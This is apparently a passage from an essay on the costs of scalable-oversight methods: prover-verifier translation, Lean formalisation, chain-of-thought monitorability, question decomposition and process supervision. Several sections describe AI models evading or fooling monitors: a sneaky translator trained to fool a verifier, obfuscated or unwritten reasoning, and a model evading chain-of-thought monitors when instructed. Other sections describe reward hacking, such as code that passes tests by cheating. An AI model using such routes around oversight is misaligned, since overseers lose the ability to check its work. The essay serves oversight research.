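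These cases are common, since the solver got 43% of the test problems wrong. Kim and Lee did not report how often the verifier accepted the faithful translator's versions of those wrong solutions, which would be a better measure of the method's value for oversight than the pair's accuracy. The translator may also have trained on too few wrong solutions, because its training problems were the same 8,000 used to train the solver, which had probably learned to solve many of them.

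### What the accuracy figures show

On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time alone and 56.9% with its translator, a difference of one problem. The ordinary game had reached only 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

The near-perfect agreement is not very impressive, because the prompt gave the translator the solver's final answer and instructed it to end with that answer. A model that can copy a number will lose almost no accuracy this way. The experiment needed to test whether the rewritten solutions were easier to check, and there is little evidence on that. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, but they found that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

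One of their examples suggests that a shorter solution is not always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The trained solver wrote out both steps, 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's version calculated 126 books for today and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. The two versions are nearly identical, so a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right. A verifier that can add may not need to see that step, so training against it puts little pressure on the translator to include it. In this one example, the solver's own text was the easiest of the three to check.

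The comparison with 22.3% probably exaggerates what the translator contributed. The ordinary prover spent half its training in the sneaky role, and it could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of reasoning may have been another main cause of the tax. A fairer baseline would be a single model that reasons before writing a proof, with the verifier reading only the proof. If that model also reached about 57%, a separate translator would be unnecessary.

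Reasoning models already work this way, writing a long chain of thought before a short answer. Llama-2, released in 2023, did not. For a developer today, the retrofit might therefore mean training only the final write-up against a weak verifier, a smaller change than the one Kim and Lee tested.

### The price of a second text

Translation makes solutions legible by using more computing instead of giving up accuracy. If the translation is as long as the solution, the system writes twice as much, and by Leike's rule the tax is about 100%. The alternative is to use the less accurate prover and let it retry when it fails. If the attempts are independent and the checker is perfect, making up the lost accuracy would take about 33% more computing on OpenAI's figures and about 156% more on Kim and Lee's. Both estimates are optimistic, but they show that translation doesn't clearly take less computing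 than retrying on short problems.

Translation takes much less compute, relative to the solution, as problems get harder. If a solver writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and the translator explains the result in 1,000, translation adds 5% to the text the system writes. If people check only one answer in ten, and the translator runs only when they ask, it adds 0.5% on average. The translator also has to read the solution, but models use far less compute to read text than to write it. Kim and Lee trained only a small add-on to the original weights for each job, so one copy of the base model could serve as both solver and translator, and storage need not double.

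The overseer gets an argument for the answer, which is enough if the overseer only needs to know whether the answer is right. But it may not be the argument the solver used. The prompt told the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward depended only on the final answer and the verifier's score. The translator could therefore write a tidy derivation for an answer that the solver had guessed or found in a leaked answer key. Someone who wants to know how the solver reached the answer has to read the solver's own reasoning.

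### Translating for a proof checker

A translator can also write for a verifier that is very hard to fool, such as the kernel of Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. The kernel is a small program that checks that each step of a proof follows by fixed rules. It can check difficult proofs that it could never find. Its soundness doesn't depend on training, so no sneaky translator is needed to find its weaknesses.

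According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026, and the Lean version was finished the next day. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus and for how long. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid motion can break down, and that GPT-6 Astra, a considerably weaker model, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. So the model that writes the Lean version doesn't have to be as capable as the one that finds the proof, at least when it has a complete proof to work from.

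Lean's kernel guarantees soundness but not completeness, because a correct proof may never be formalized in Lean. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share at about a third. A result without a Lean proof may still be correct, but people have to check it themselves. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired another 14.

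Checking a proof in Lean does not make it readable, so understanding it takes separate work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a Lean proof 13 million lines long. Andrew Wiles's original took up 129 pages, but it relied on a large body of earlier mathematics that the Lean version had to include. Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a grant to formalise the theorem said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Axiom Math, a startup, has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood. OpenAI called its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts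 to organise groups to make sense of them.

### What formalisation costs

Before AI could do the work, formalising a major proof took years. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, says that formalising the proof of Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres took ten years and more than twenty contributors. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a recent theorem by Peter Scholze, ran from December 2020 to July 2022.

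The best cost figures for formalisation by AI come from *Beyond the Library* (2026), in which Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues formalised the main theorems of seven research papers. At list prices for the models, each paper cost between $438 and $4,527, and all seven together cost $13,681. The team paid about $1,200 over six months using flat-rate subscriptions, but the list price is the better guide to the computing involved, since a subscription can cost much less than the usage it covers. One of the papers was OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Formalising it cost $2,481 and took 14,831 lines of Lean, compared with about 33,000 lines in another team's version.

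Individual mathematicians can now formalize longer papers. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, turned a 145-page paper into 270,000 lines of Lean, nearly 1,900 per page, in about 36 hours using several $200-a-month subscriptions. A cheap model wrote much of the code and got about 80% of it right, and stronger models repaired the rest. The time needed is also falling quickly. The Fermat proof took 11 days and about six billion output tokens in August, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.

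Whether this is a large tax depends on what it cost to find the proof. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that OpenAI spent between $100 and $1,000 of computing on each of its October results. If formalising one of them costs as much as the papers in *Beyond the Library* did, formalising it could easily cost more than finding it. For the Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, formalisation added 19% to the elapsed time and probably much less to the computing, although OpenAI gave no separate figure for the computing. The cost of formalising a proof depends largely on its length and on how much of the background is already in Lean, and neither has much to do with how hard the proof was to find. The tax is therefore likely to be smallest, as a percentage, for the discoveries that took the most computing.

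### Checking that Lean proved the right thing

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original theorem. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the meanings differed. Their system formalised 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, using between 11 and 275 million tokens on each, and Lean accepted all of them. Four specialists then compared the 494 formal statements with the papers, two specialists to each paper. About 4% of the statements (21) did not match, including 6 of the 24 from the worst paper.

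Some of these errors arose because the system could add assumptions that seemed to be missing when it repeatedly failed to prove a statement. Sometimes the paper did make those assumptions elsewhere. In other cases, the system assumed key facts that it was supposed to derive, and Lean accepted the easier theorem. A translator that cannot get an invalid proof past Lean's kernel can still change the statement being proved, whether or not it intends to deceive.

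To guard against this, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and another compare the translation with the original. Once the system had chosen a formal statement, the agents writing the proof could not change it. The system also tested each new definition by trying to prove simple facts that should follow from it. Human experts still checked the final statements. They also had to check the axioms, because five of the seven formalisations assumed between one and three results without proof. One of those results was a bound whose published proof depended on a false lemma, which the system discovered while trying to formalise the proof.

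*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) points out that human reviewers need to read only the definitions and theorem statements, often a tiny fraction of a paper, and not the whole proof. But reviewers have to know both the mathematics and Lean, and their time doesn't get cheaper when models do. *EconCSLib* (2026), a collection of 24 formalised papers in economics and computer science, had grown to 986,391 lines by July. An AI judge had concluded that the statements were correct, but the "expensive" human check was still to come. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

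This check is easiest when people have already written the formal statement. The Fermat project could use a program to confirm that its theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so nobody had to interpret a new statement. The same approach works for famous conjectures and published benchmarks, but not for most of the questions that scalable oversight is meant for. For example, there is no agreed formal statement of what makes one public transit plan better than another, so a translator has to explain that choice to a reader who can be fooled.

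## Keeping the model's reasoning readable

A translator's argument may differ from the one the solver used, so a supervisor who wants to follow the solver's own reasoning has to read its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing directly to keep this text readable.

A supervisor also needs the text to be complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates the legibility of a chain of thought (whether a person can follow it) from its coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output). Emmons and colleagues used a language model to score several frontier models on both, and the scores were high. But they tested how models reason by default, and they recommend separate stress tests for models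 that deliberately evade a monitor.

### A reward for staying in one language

When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward for language consistency to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers rewarded the model for the share of words in its chain of thought that matched the language of the question, and added this reward to the others. For an English question, a chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones scores 0.9.

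The training algorithm may have helped to limit the loss of accuracy. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, correctness cancels out and the model learns nothing from it. Even small differences in language then have a full effect on training. If half the attempts earn 1.00 for language and half earn 0.98, for example, the algorithm rescales these rewards to +1 and −1. The language reward competes with correctness only when some attempts succeed and others fail, because it can then narrow the gap between a wrong answer in pure English and a right answer in mixed languages.

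DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a model with seven billion parameters with and without it. Language mixing increased as training went on without the reward but stayed under control with it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The comparison used one small model, so it doesn't show how the reward affected accuracy in the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

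The reward also helps supervisors very little, because it counts words. A model can earn the full reward with English sentences that make no sense or that omit the step a supervisor most needs to see.

### Two meanings of "monitorability tax"

A developer could reward a model when a monitor, a second model that reads its chain of thought, finds nothing wrong. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported that GPT-4o could monitor a more capable OpenAI model, and that it did much better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. This result is encouraging for oversight by a weaker party, and it makes training on the monitor's verdicts attractive. A small amount of this training did produce a more capable agent. However, training directly on the chain of thought can make it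 less informative, and developers can't easily tell when that has happened.

Baker and colleagues therefore suggested that developers may have to accept a *monitorability tax*, which is the improvement they give up by not putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. The size of this tax is hard to estimate because it depends on how much of that training would have been safe.

Developers can also score the reasoning for some purposes and not others. DeepSeek scored only R1's final summary when training it to be helpful, so as to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored the reasoning as well when training it to be harmless. Some of this pressure on the reasoning is avoidable. A company that wants to show users a presentable chain of thought can have another model write a summary, much as Kim and Lee's translator rewrites a solution, and leave the original alone.

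OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) uses the same term differently. A developer can run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor, and the tax is the extra computing it needs, along with any loss of capability. Both can be measured, unlike the value of training that never took place.

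### How OpenAI measured monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint. It built 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 test environments in total. Some change the model's input and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify which approach the model took. The rest concern a known property of the output. For example, if a coding task can't be done honestly but the model's program passes the tests anyway, the monitor should find signs of cheating in the reasoning.

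The g-mean² score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0.

When a test uses hints, the calculation has to allow for answers the model would have given anyway. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) explains how. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time when a hint points to it. The hint accounts for (80 − 20) / 80 = 75% of the wrong answers given with the hint. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of those answers, it has caught 60 / 75 = 80% of the cases it could have caught. If it also correctly clears 90% of the other cases, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

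OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly easy to monitor by this measure. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and outputs in almost every setting, and models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning did not significantly reduce monitorability. The exceptions included a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low.

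### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test whether this makes larger models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding problems, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort.

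The researchers plotted monitorability against the average pass rate on three benchmarks covering graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition and programming contests. Raising a model's effort changes both its capability and how much it writes, so they interpolated between the effort levels they had tested to compare models of different sizes at the same capability.

OpenAI found that a developer who would otherwise run a large model at low effort could generally run a smaller one at higher effort, get similar capability and monitor it better. This takes more computing. If the developer used the same amount of computing to let the large model think for longer, the large model would be somewhat more capable than the smaller one. OpenAI describes this loss of capability from choosing the smaller model as slight and the gain in monitorability as large.

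The extra computing the switch takes depends on how many more tokens the smaller model has to write, because the computing for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that a model a tenth of the size needs 15 times as many tokens to match the larger one. It then uses 1.5 times the computing, which is a tax of 50% by Leike's rule.

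The delay may be more noticeable to the user than the extra computing is to the company. If the smaller model writes each token in a third of the time, its answer still takes five times as long. Buying more chips would let the company serve more users at once, but it would do much less to shorten each user's wait, because the model writes its tokens in sequence. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, though it acknowledged that waiting time could affect some deployment decisions.

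The switch also works only up to the highest capability the smaller model can reach. A developer that needs the best answer from its largest model at full effort has no smaller model to switch to, and supervisors probably need help most in this case. The measurements are rough. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. OpenAI also measured capability on the same kinds of problem it had used in training, so if smaller models do worse on unfamiliar tasks, the true tax is higher.

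Developers can also use the computing power for the monitor. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors did better with more effort. Their performance improved faster with effort when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers.

### Asking follow-up questions

A supervisor can also get more text to read by asking the model a follow-up question after it answers. OpenAI kept the original question, reasoning and answer in the model's context, then asked, for example, whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. The model reasoned again before replying, and the monitor read the new reasoning too.

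Follow-up questions made monitoring more accurate on average across four OpenAI reasoning models, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Asking the same question repeatedly and showing the monitor all the new chains of thought helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's replies, so much of the useful information was in the reasoning. OpenAI used only a few forms of question and calls the results preliminary. It compares the method to confessions, in which a developer trains a model to report on its own behaviour.

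Follow-up questions use computing only when someone asks them. If a follow-up takes a fifth as much computing as the original answer and the supervisor asks about one answer in a hundred, total computing rises by 0.2%. The model in daily use stays the same, so it loses no accuracy and ordinary users wait no longer. But someone still has to choose which answers to question, and a supervisor who relies on the monitor for this will miss answers whose original reasoning looked harmless.

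### What the training data changes

Developers can get some improvements in monitorability without giving anything up. Researchers had noticed that monitorability often rises early in reinforcement learning, even though the reward doesn't target it. Xiong and colleagues tested how far this rise depends on the training problems. They trained two small models, with about 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and mixtures of these. The instruction-following problems had requirements that a program can verify.

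To measure monitorability, they mostly used hints that pointed to wrong answers. One attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another looked like leaked code from the grading system. A monitor then judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The highest average g-mean² scores for four kinds of training were:

| Training problems | 1.5-billion model | 4-billion model |
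|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.420 | 0.542 |
| Everything | 0.500 | 0.633 |
| Everything except instruction following, then instruction following only | 0.566 | 0.639 |

Adding instruction-following problems to the mixture raised the score by 0.08 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger one. Capability also improved during training on the full mixture, so this addition appears to have almost no downside. The run in the last row is harder to judge because it took 1,200 training steps instead of 800. Half of those steps used only instruction-following problems, and training the smaller model on nothing else substantially lowered its capability. Science problems helped less, and training the larger model on them alone made it harder to monitor on coding questions.

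Most of the gain came in the first 300 steps. After that, training on science produced no further gain on average, and training on mathematics reversed some of the earlier gain. More capable models weren't reliably easier to monitor. The correlation between capability and monitorability was positive in some subjects and negative in others, and it differed between the two models.

The length of reasoning allowed in training also mattered. When the researchers trained the smaller model on mathematics and raised the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, while its accuracy rose slightly. This is compatible with OpenAI's result that more thinking makes a model easier to monitor, because that result was about how much a trained model writes in use. But shorter reasoning isn't necessarily better. NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models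 reduce transparency* (2026) summarises another study, which found that penalising models for long reasoning preserved most of their accuracy but left the text much less informative about what determined their answers.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the "free gift". First, the monitor had 32 billion parameters, at least eight times as many as the models whose reasoning it read, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker reader could have followed that reasoning. Second, higher monitorability scores tended to go with more attention to the question and less attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model might therefore score well because its reasoning mentions whatever is in the prompt, even if its answer doesn't depend on that reasoning. Xiong and colleagues checked this by changing the conclusion of a chain of thought and seeing whether the final answer changed with it.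 The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores in the larger model, but agreement varied more by subject in the smaller one.

### Shorter reasoning that is still monitorable

DiffusionGemma is a harder test of whether a model has to give anything up to keep its reasoning readable, because its design gives it more room to reason in ways people can't read. Google describes it as an experimental model built for speed. Ordinary language models write one token at a time, but DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times before moving on to the next. It usually needs only 12 to 16 revisions. From one revision to the next, it passes along both the current tokens and lists of numbers that people can't read directly.

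*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the ordinary model Google based it on. One measure is opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that runs without passing through something a person can interpret. If the lists of numbers are unreadable, the upper bound on this depth is 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, 28.6 times the 21,235 for Gemma 4.

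Most of that difference disappears if people can read the intermediate states. The researchers replaced the lists of numbers with a few likely tokens at each position, keeping only those the model gave a probability above 3%. Scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks didn't fall. Even at the first revision, more than 85% of the tokens kept matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position. If these states count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, which is 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

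Engels and colleagues then ran the monitorability tests that OpenAI had made public. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every test, which should have made it harder to monitor. Developers can't set how long either model reasons, so the researchers couldn't compare them at equal length.

DiffusionGemma is also less capable than Gemma 4. DataNorth's *Google releases DiffusionGemma 26B-A4B* reports Google's figures of 77.6% for DiffusionGemma and 82.6% for Gemma 4 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 69.1% and 77.1% on coding. DiffusionGemma's users give up accuracy for speed, apparently without losing monitorability, but OpenAI compared models at equal capability and this comparison doesn't. The reasoning in the monitorability tests also ran over many blocks, and the model has to carry its reasoning from one block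 to the next in ordinary text. Reasoning that fits inside a single block could be harder to follow.

In one example, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A reader of the finished text would not see a digit that the calculation had needed.

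Monitoring the intermediate states would catch this, but recording even one token per position for 12 to 16 revisions would give the monitor 12 to 16 times as much to read. Engels and colleagues expect such monitoring to take more resources in practice, and didn't try it in a working product.

### What models can do without writing

Monitoring written reasoning has added little expense, largely because models needed to write it anyway. If models can solve the same problems without writing out their reasoning, developers have a reason to skip the text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes one way to do this, the looped Transformer, which sends tokens through the same block of the network several times before writing anything. This takes less compute than producing more text, but it is harder to inspect. TNW (2026) notes that OpenAI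 hasn't confirmed reports that it limited visibility into GPT-6 Astra to make the model more capable.

GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested it on 37 benchmarks, most of which allowed only a one-token answer. It got 77% on competition mathematics, against 39% for GPT-5.5, and 92% against 28% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The average gain across all the benchmarks was 19.5 percentage points. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* also found it much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that require several linked steps.

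The researchers tried to use these results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.5 the estimate was three minutes. For Astra they think it is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on how they handled longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the existing tasks were too easy to show where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two hours or more and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. Without these, the estimate was two and a half hours. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on some tasks that long. It is clearer that the time horizon grew than by how much. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the same group's median forecast, based on data up to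 April 2026, was that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

Text can help a model even when it contains no reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition problem raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 points, presumably because the extra tokens let it compute more before answering. The numbers would give a monitor no information. The effect didn't hold on every test, and a short run of numbers lowered accuracy on one test of strategic reasoning.

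OpenAI's tests indicate that Astra could evade monitors of its chain of thought under adversarial conditions, mainly when OpenAI told it to. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes the company's ability to rely on such monitoring as "progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*).

When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the supervisor can read those steps without requiring any extra output. But Astra solved 97% of a set of grade-school word problems with a single token each. Requiring it to write 200 tokens of working per problem would make the output about 200 times as long and raise accuracy by at most three percentage points. The supervisor would also have less reason to believe that the answer came from the working than if the model had needed it.

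## Checking each step of the work

A supervisor learns little from reading a model's reasoning if the model would have given the same answer without it. Developers can make the steps matter more by giving parts of the question to separate copies of the model, or by rewarding each step as well as the result. Both approaches restore some of the process checks in amplification, where a person helped split every question and recombine the answers. The cost depends on who judges the steps and whether later success can override that judgement.

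### Subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of prompting a model to reason before it answers. In ordinary chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning as one continuous text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it also writes one continuous text, but as a series of subquestions and answers.

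In factored decomposition, the closest of these methods to amplification, the model lists subquestions, and a fresh copy answers each one in a separate context, without seeing the original question or the other subquestions. The model then updates the list, filling in answers where later subquestions depend on earlier ones, until it has what it needs. In a final call, the model reads the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses an answer. Unlike amplification, the method involves no person and doesn't train the model on the results.

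The researchers tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. They also measured faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so they checked whether the answers changed when they cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from it, or had the user suggest a wrong answer.

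| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

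The model scored 79.7% on these questions when it saw worked examples but answered directly. Chain of thought raised the score to 86.0%. Using separate contexts lowered it to 81.8%, which removed 4.2 of the 6.3 points that chain of thought had added.

Decomposition in one context seems to lower performance by only 0.4 points, and it made answers depend more on the written steps. But it also made the model easier to sway with a wrong suggestion. A developer can't get the full benefit of isolation just by asking for the reasoning in a question-and-answer format.

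Even with separate contexts, much of the reasoning did not influence the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read samples of reasoning with inserted mistakes and judged that over two-thirds contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but the answer changed in only about a third.

### How isolation helps and hurts

One test question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model splits it into two subquestions. One copy answers that The Shins formed in 1996, another that Paramore formed in 2004, and the final call compares the dates and answers yes.

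Suppose the user adds, "I think the answer is no." A model writing an ordinary chain of thought has this suggestion in its context and may give a wrong date that supports it. The copy that answers "When was the band The Shins formed?" does not receive the suggestion, so the suggestion can't bias the date it gives. The final call can still defer to the user, but its answer would then contradict the two dates already written down, and a supervisor could see the contradiction.

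Isolation causes failures when a subquestion depends on something the copy can't see. If the model had asked "When did the other band form?", the copy would not know which band the model meant. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw failures of this kind, and sometimes the model repeated the unanswerable subquestion instead of rewording it.

Isolating each step can remove useful context as well as misleading context. In another test, users described their own views before asking a question, and the researchers counted how often the model disagreed with them. A model that ignored the users' views would disagree half the time. The tested model disagreed 14.7% of the time with separate contexts and 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers did not count the higher rate as greater faithfulness, because the model had probably failed to pass on the information about the user.

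The accuracy cost depends on how often misleading context appears. Subtracting the losses in the table from the ordinary scores gives 64.7% for chain of thought and 72.6% for separate contexts when every user suggests a wrong answer. If a share q of users do so, the two methods are equally accurate when

86.0 − 21.3q = 81.8 − 9.2q,

which gives q ≈ 0.35. Below about 35%, separate contexts have a positive performance tax, and above it the tax is negative.

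Separate contexts also take more computing, which the accuracy figures leave out. For the question about the bands, chain of thought takes two calls, one to reason and one to answer. Separate contexts take five: one to list the subquestions, two to answer them, one to confirm that the list is complete, and one to choose the final answer. The model also has to process separate instructions and examples for each call. It can answer the two subquestions at the same time, so the delay grows by less than the computing.

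These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one model that was not specially trained to split questions, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought such training might reduce the trade-off.

### Human labels on the steps

Separate contexts make steps easier to check, but someone still has to check them. OpenAI paid people to do this. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on every step. They used each kind of feedback to train a reward model, which scores solutions.

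The labellers read solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator x, and the fraction equals 2/5. The solution's steps include x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14, which leads to the right answer, 14. A labeller can check each of these lines without solving the whole problem.

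The process-supervised reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step of a solution was correct, and the solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A single doubtful step could therefore give the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17.

To test the reward models, a fixed version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model chose one. The process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, well ahead of the outcome-supervised model. The researchers also used 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions to each question, the process-supervised model scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised model 63.8% (about 21 fewer correct answers),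 and a plain majority vote 61.3%.

Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax and attributed it to the precision of the feedback. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another attempt failed is less informative than learning which line went wrong.

The main comparison was uneven. The researchers trained the process-supervised model mostly on solutions they had picked for being convincing but wrong, and the outcome-supervised model on about ten times as many ordinary solutions. A smaller experiment corrected for this by training both kinds of reward model on identical solutions, with the large process-supervised model supplying the labels instead of people. Process supervision still did better for every amount of data tested.

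Part of process supervision's advantage over outcome supervision came from lucky solutions, which reach the right answer by wrong reasoning and still pass an automatic answer check. Outcome supervision improved noticeably when the check was replaced by the large reward model, which judged whole solutions and could reject lucky ones, but it still trailed process supervision.

The negative tax is measured against a system that already writes 100 or more solutions and picks one. A developer whose product writes only one answer would have to pay for the extra solutions before a better way of choosing could help.

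### What the labels took

A program can supply outcome labels at almost no cost for mathematics problems with an answer key, but people had to supply the step labels. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, or nearly 11 per solution. About 800,000 remained after the researchers removed those used for quality control and those where the labeller could not finish the task.

Lightman and colleagues didn't report what the labelling cost or how many hours it took. If a label took ten seconds on average, the whole set would have taken about 3,000 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Harder steps would take much longer. Before joining the main phase, labellers had to mark 30 test problems and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The researchers kept testing them afterwards and removed those whose work got worse.

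In an early phase, labellers could write the next step themselves when all of the model's suggestions were wrong, which is closer to what the person does in amplification. This was slow because some solutions went through many reasonable steps that made little progress, and others needed constant correction. OpenAI then switched to having people mark finished solutions, and the early phase supplied only about 5% of the labels.

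Choosing which solutions to label saved more effort. The researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In the smaller experiment, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

The same shortcut limits what we can learn from the experiment about scalable oversight. Finding the convincing wrong solutions requires an answer key, and the labellers also saw the correct final answer, which a weak judge would not have for a problem nobody has solved. Without the key, labelling would probably take longer and produce more mistakes, and choosing which solutions to label would save less work.

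In Leike's terms, the labels are a development tax. A company pays for them once, and a reward model can then score any number of solutions. But the labels may be less useful for a later model that makes different mistakes, or for another subject. Lightman and colleagues said nobody knew how far the negative tax would extend beyond mathematics.

### From choosing solutions to training on the scores

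DeepSeek tried process supervision while developing R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, retraining a learned step checker whenever the model exploits its mistakes takes extra computing and complicates training.

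DeepSeek found that reward models that score each step were good at ranking finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had tested. The OpenAI team deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model writing the solutions stayed fixed and could not adapt to the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek wanted to train against the scores on a large scale, and concluded that the benefit was limited compared with the extra computing. It published no accuracy figures for this comparison, and said its failures do not prove the approach can't work.

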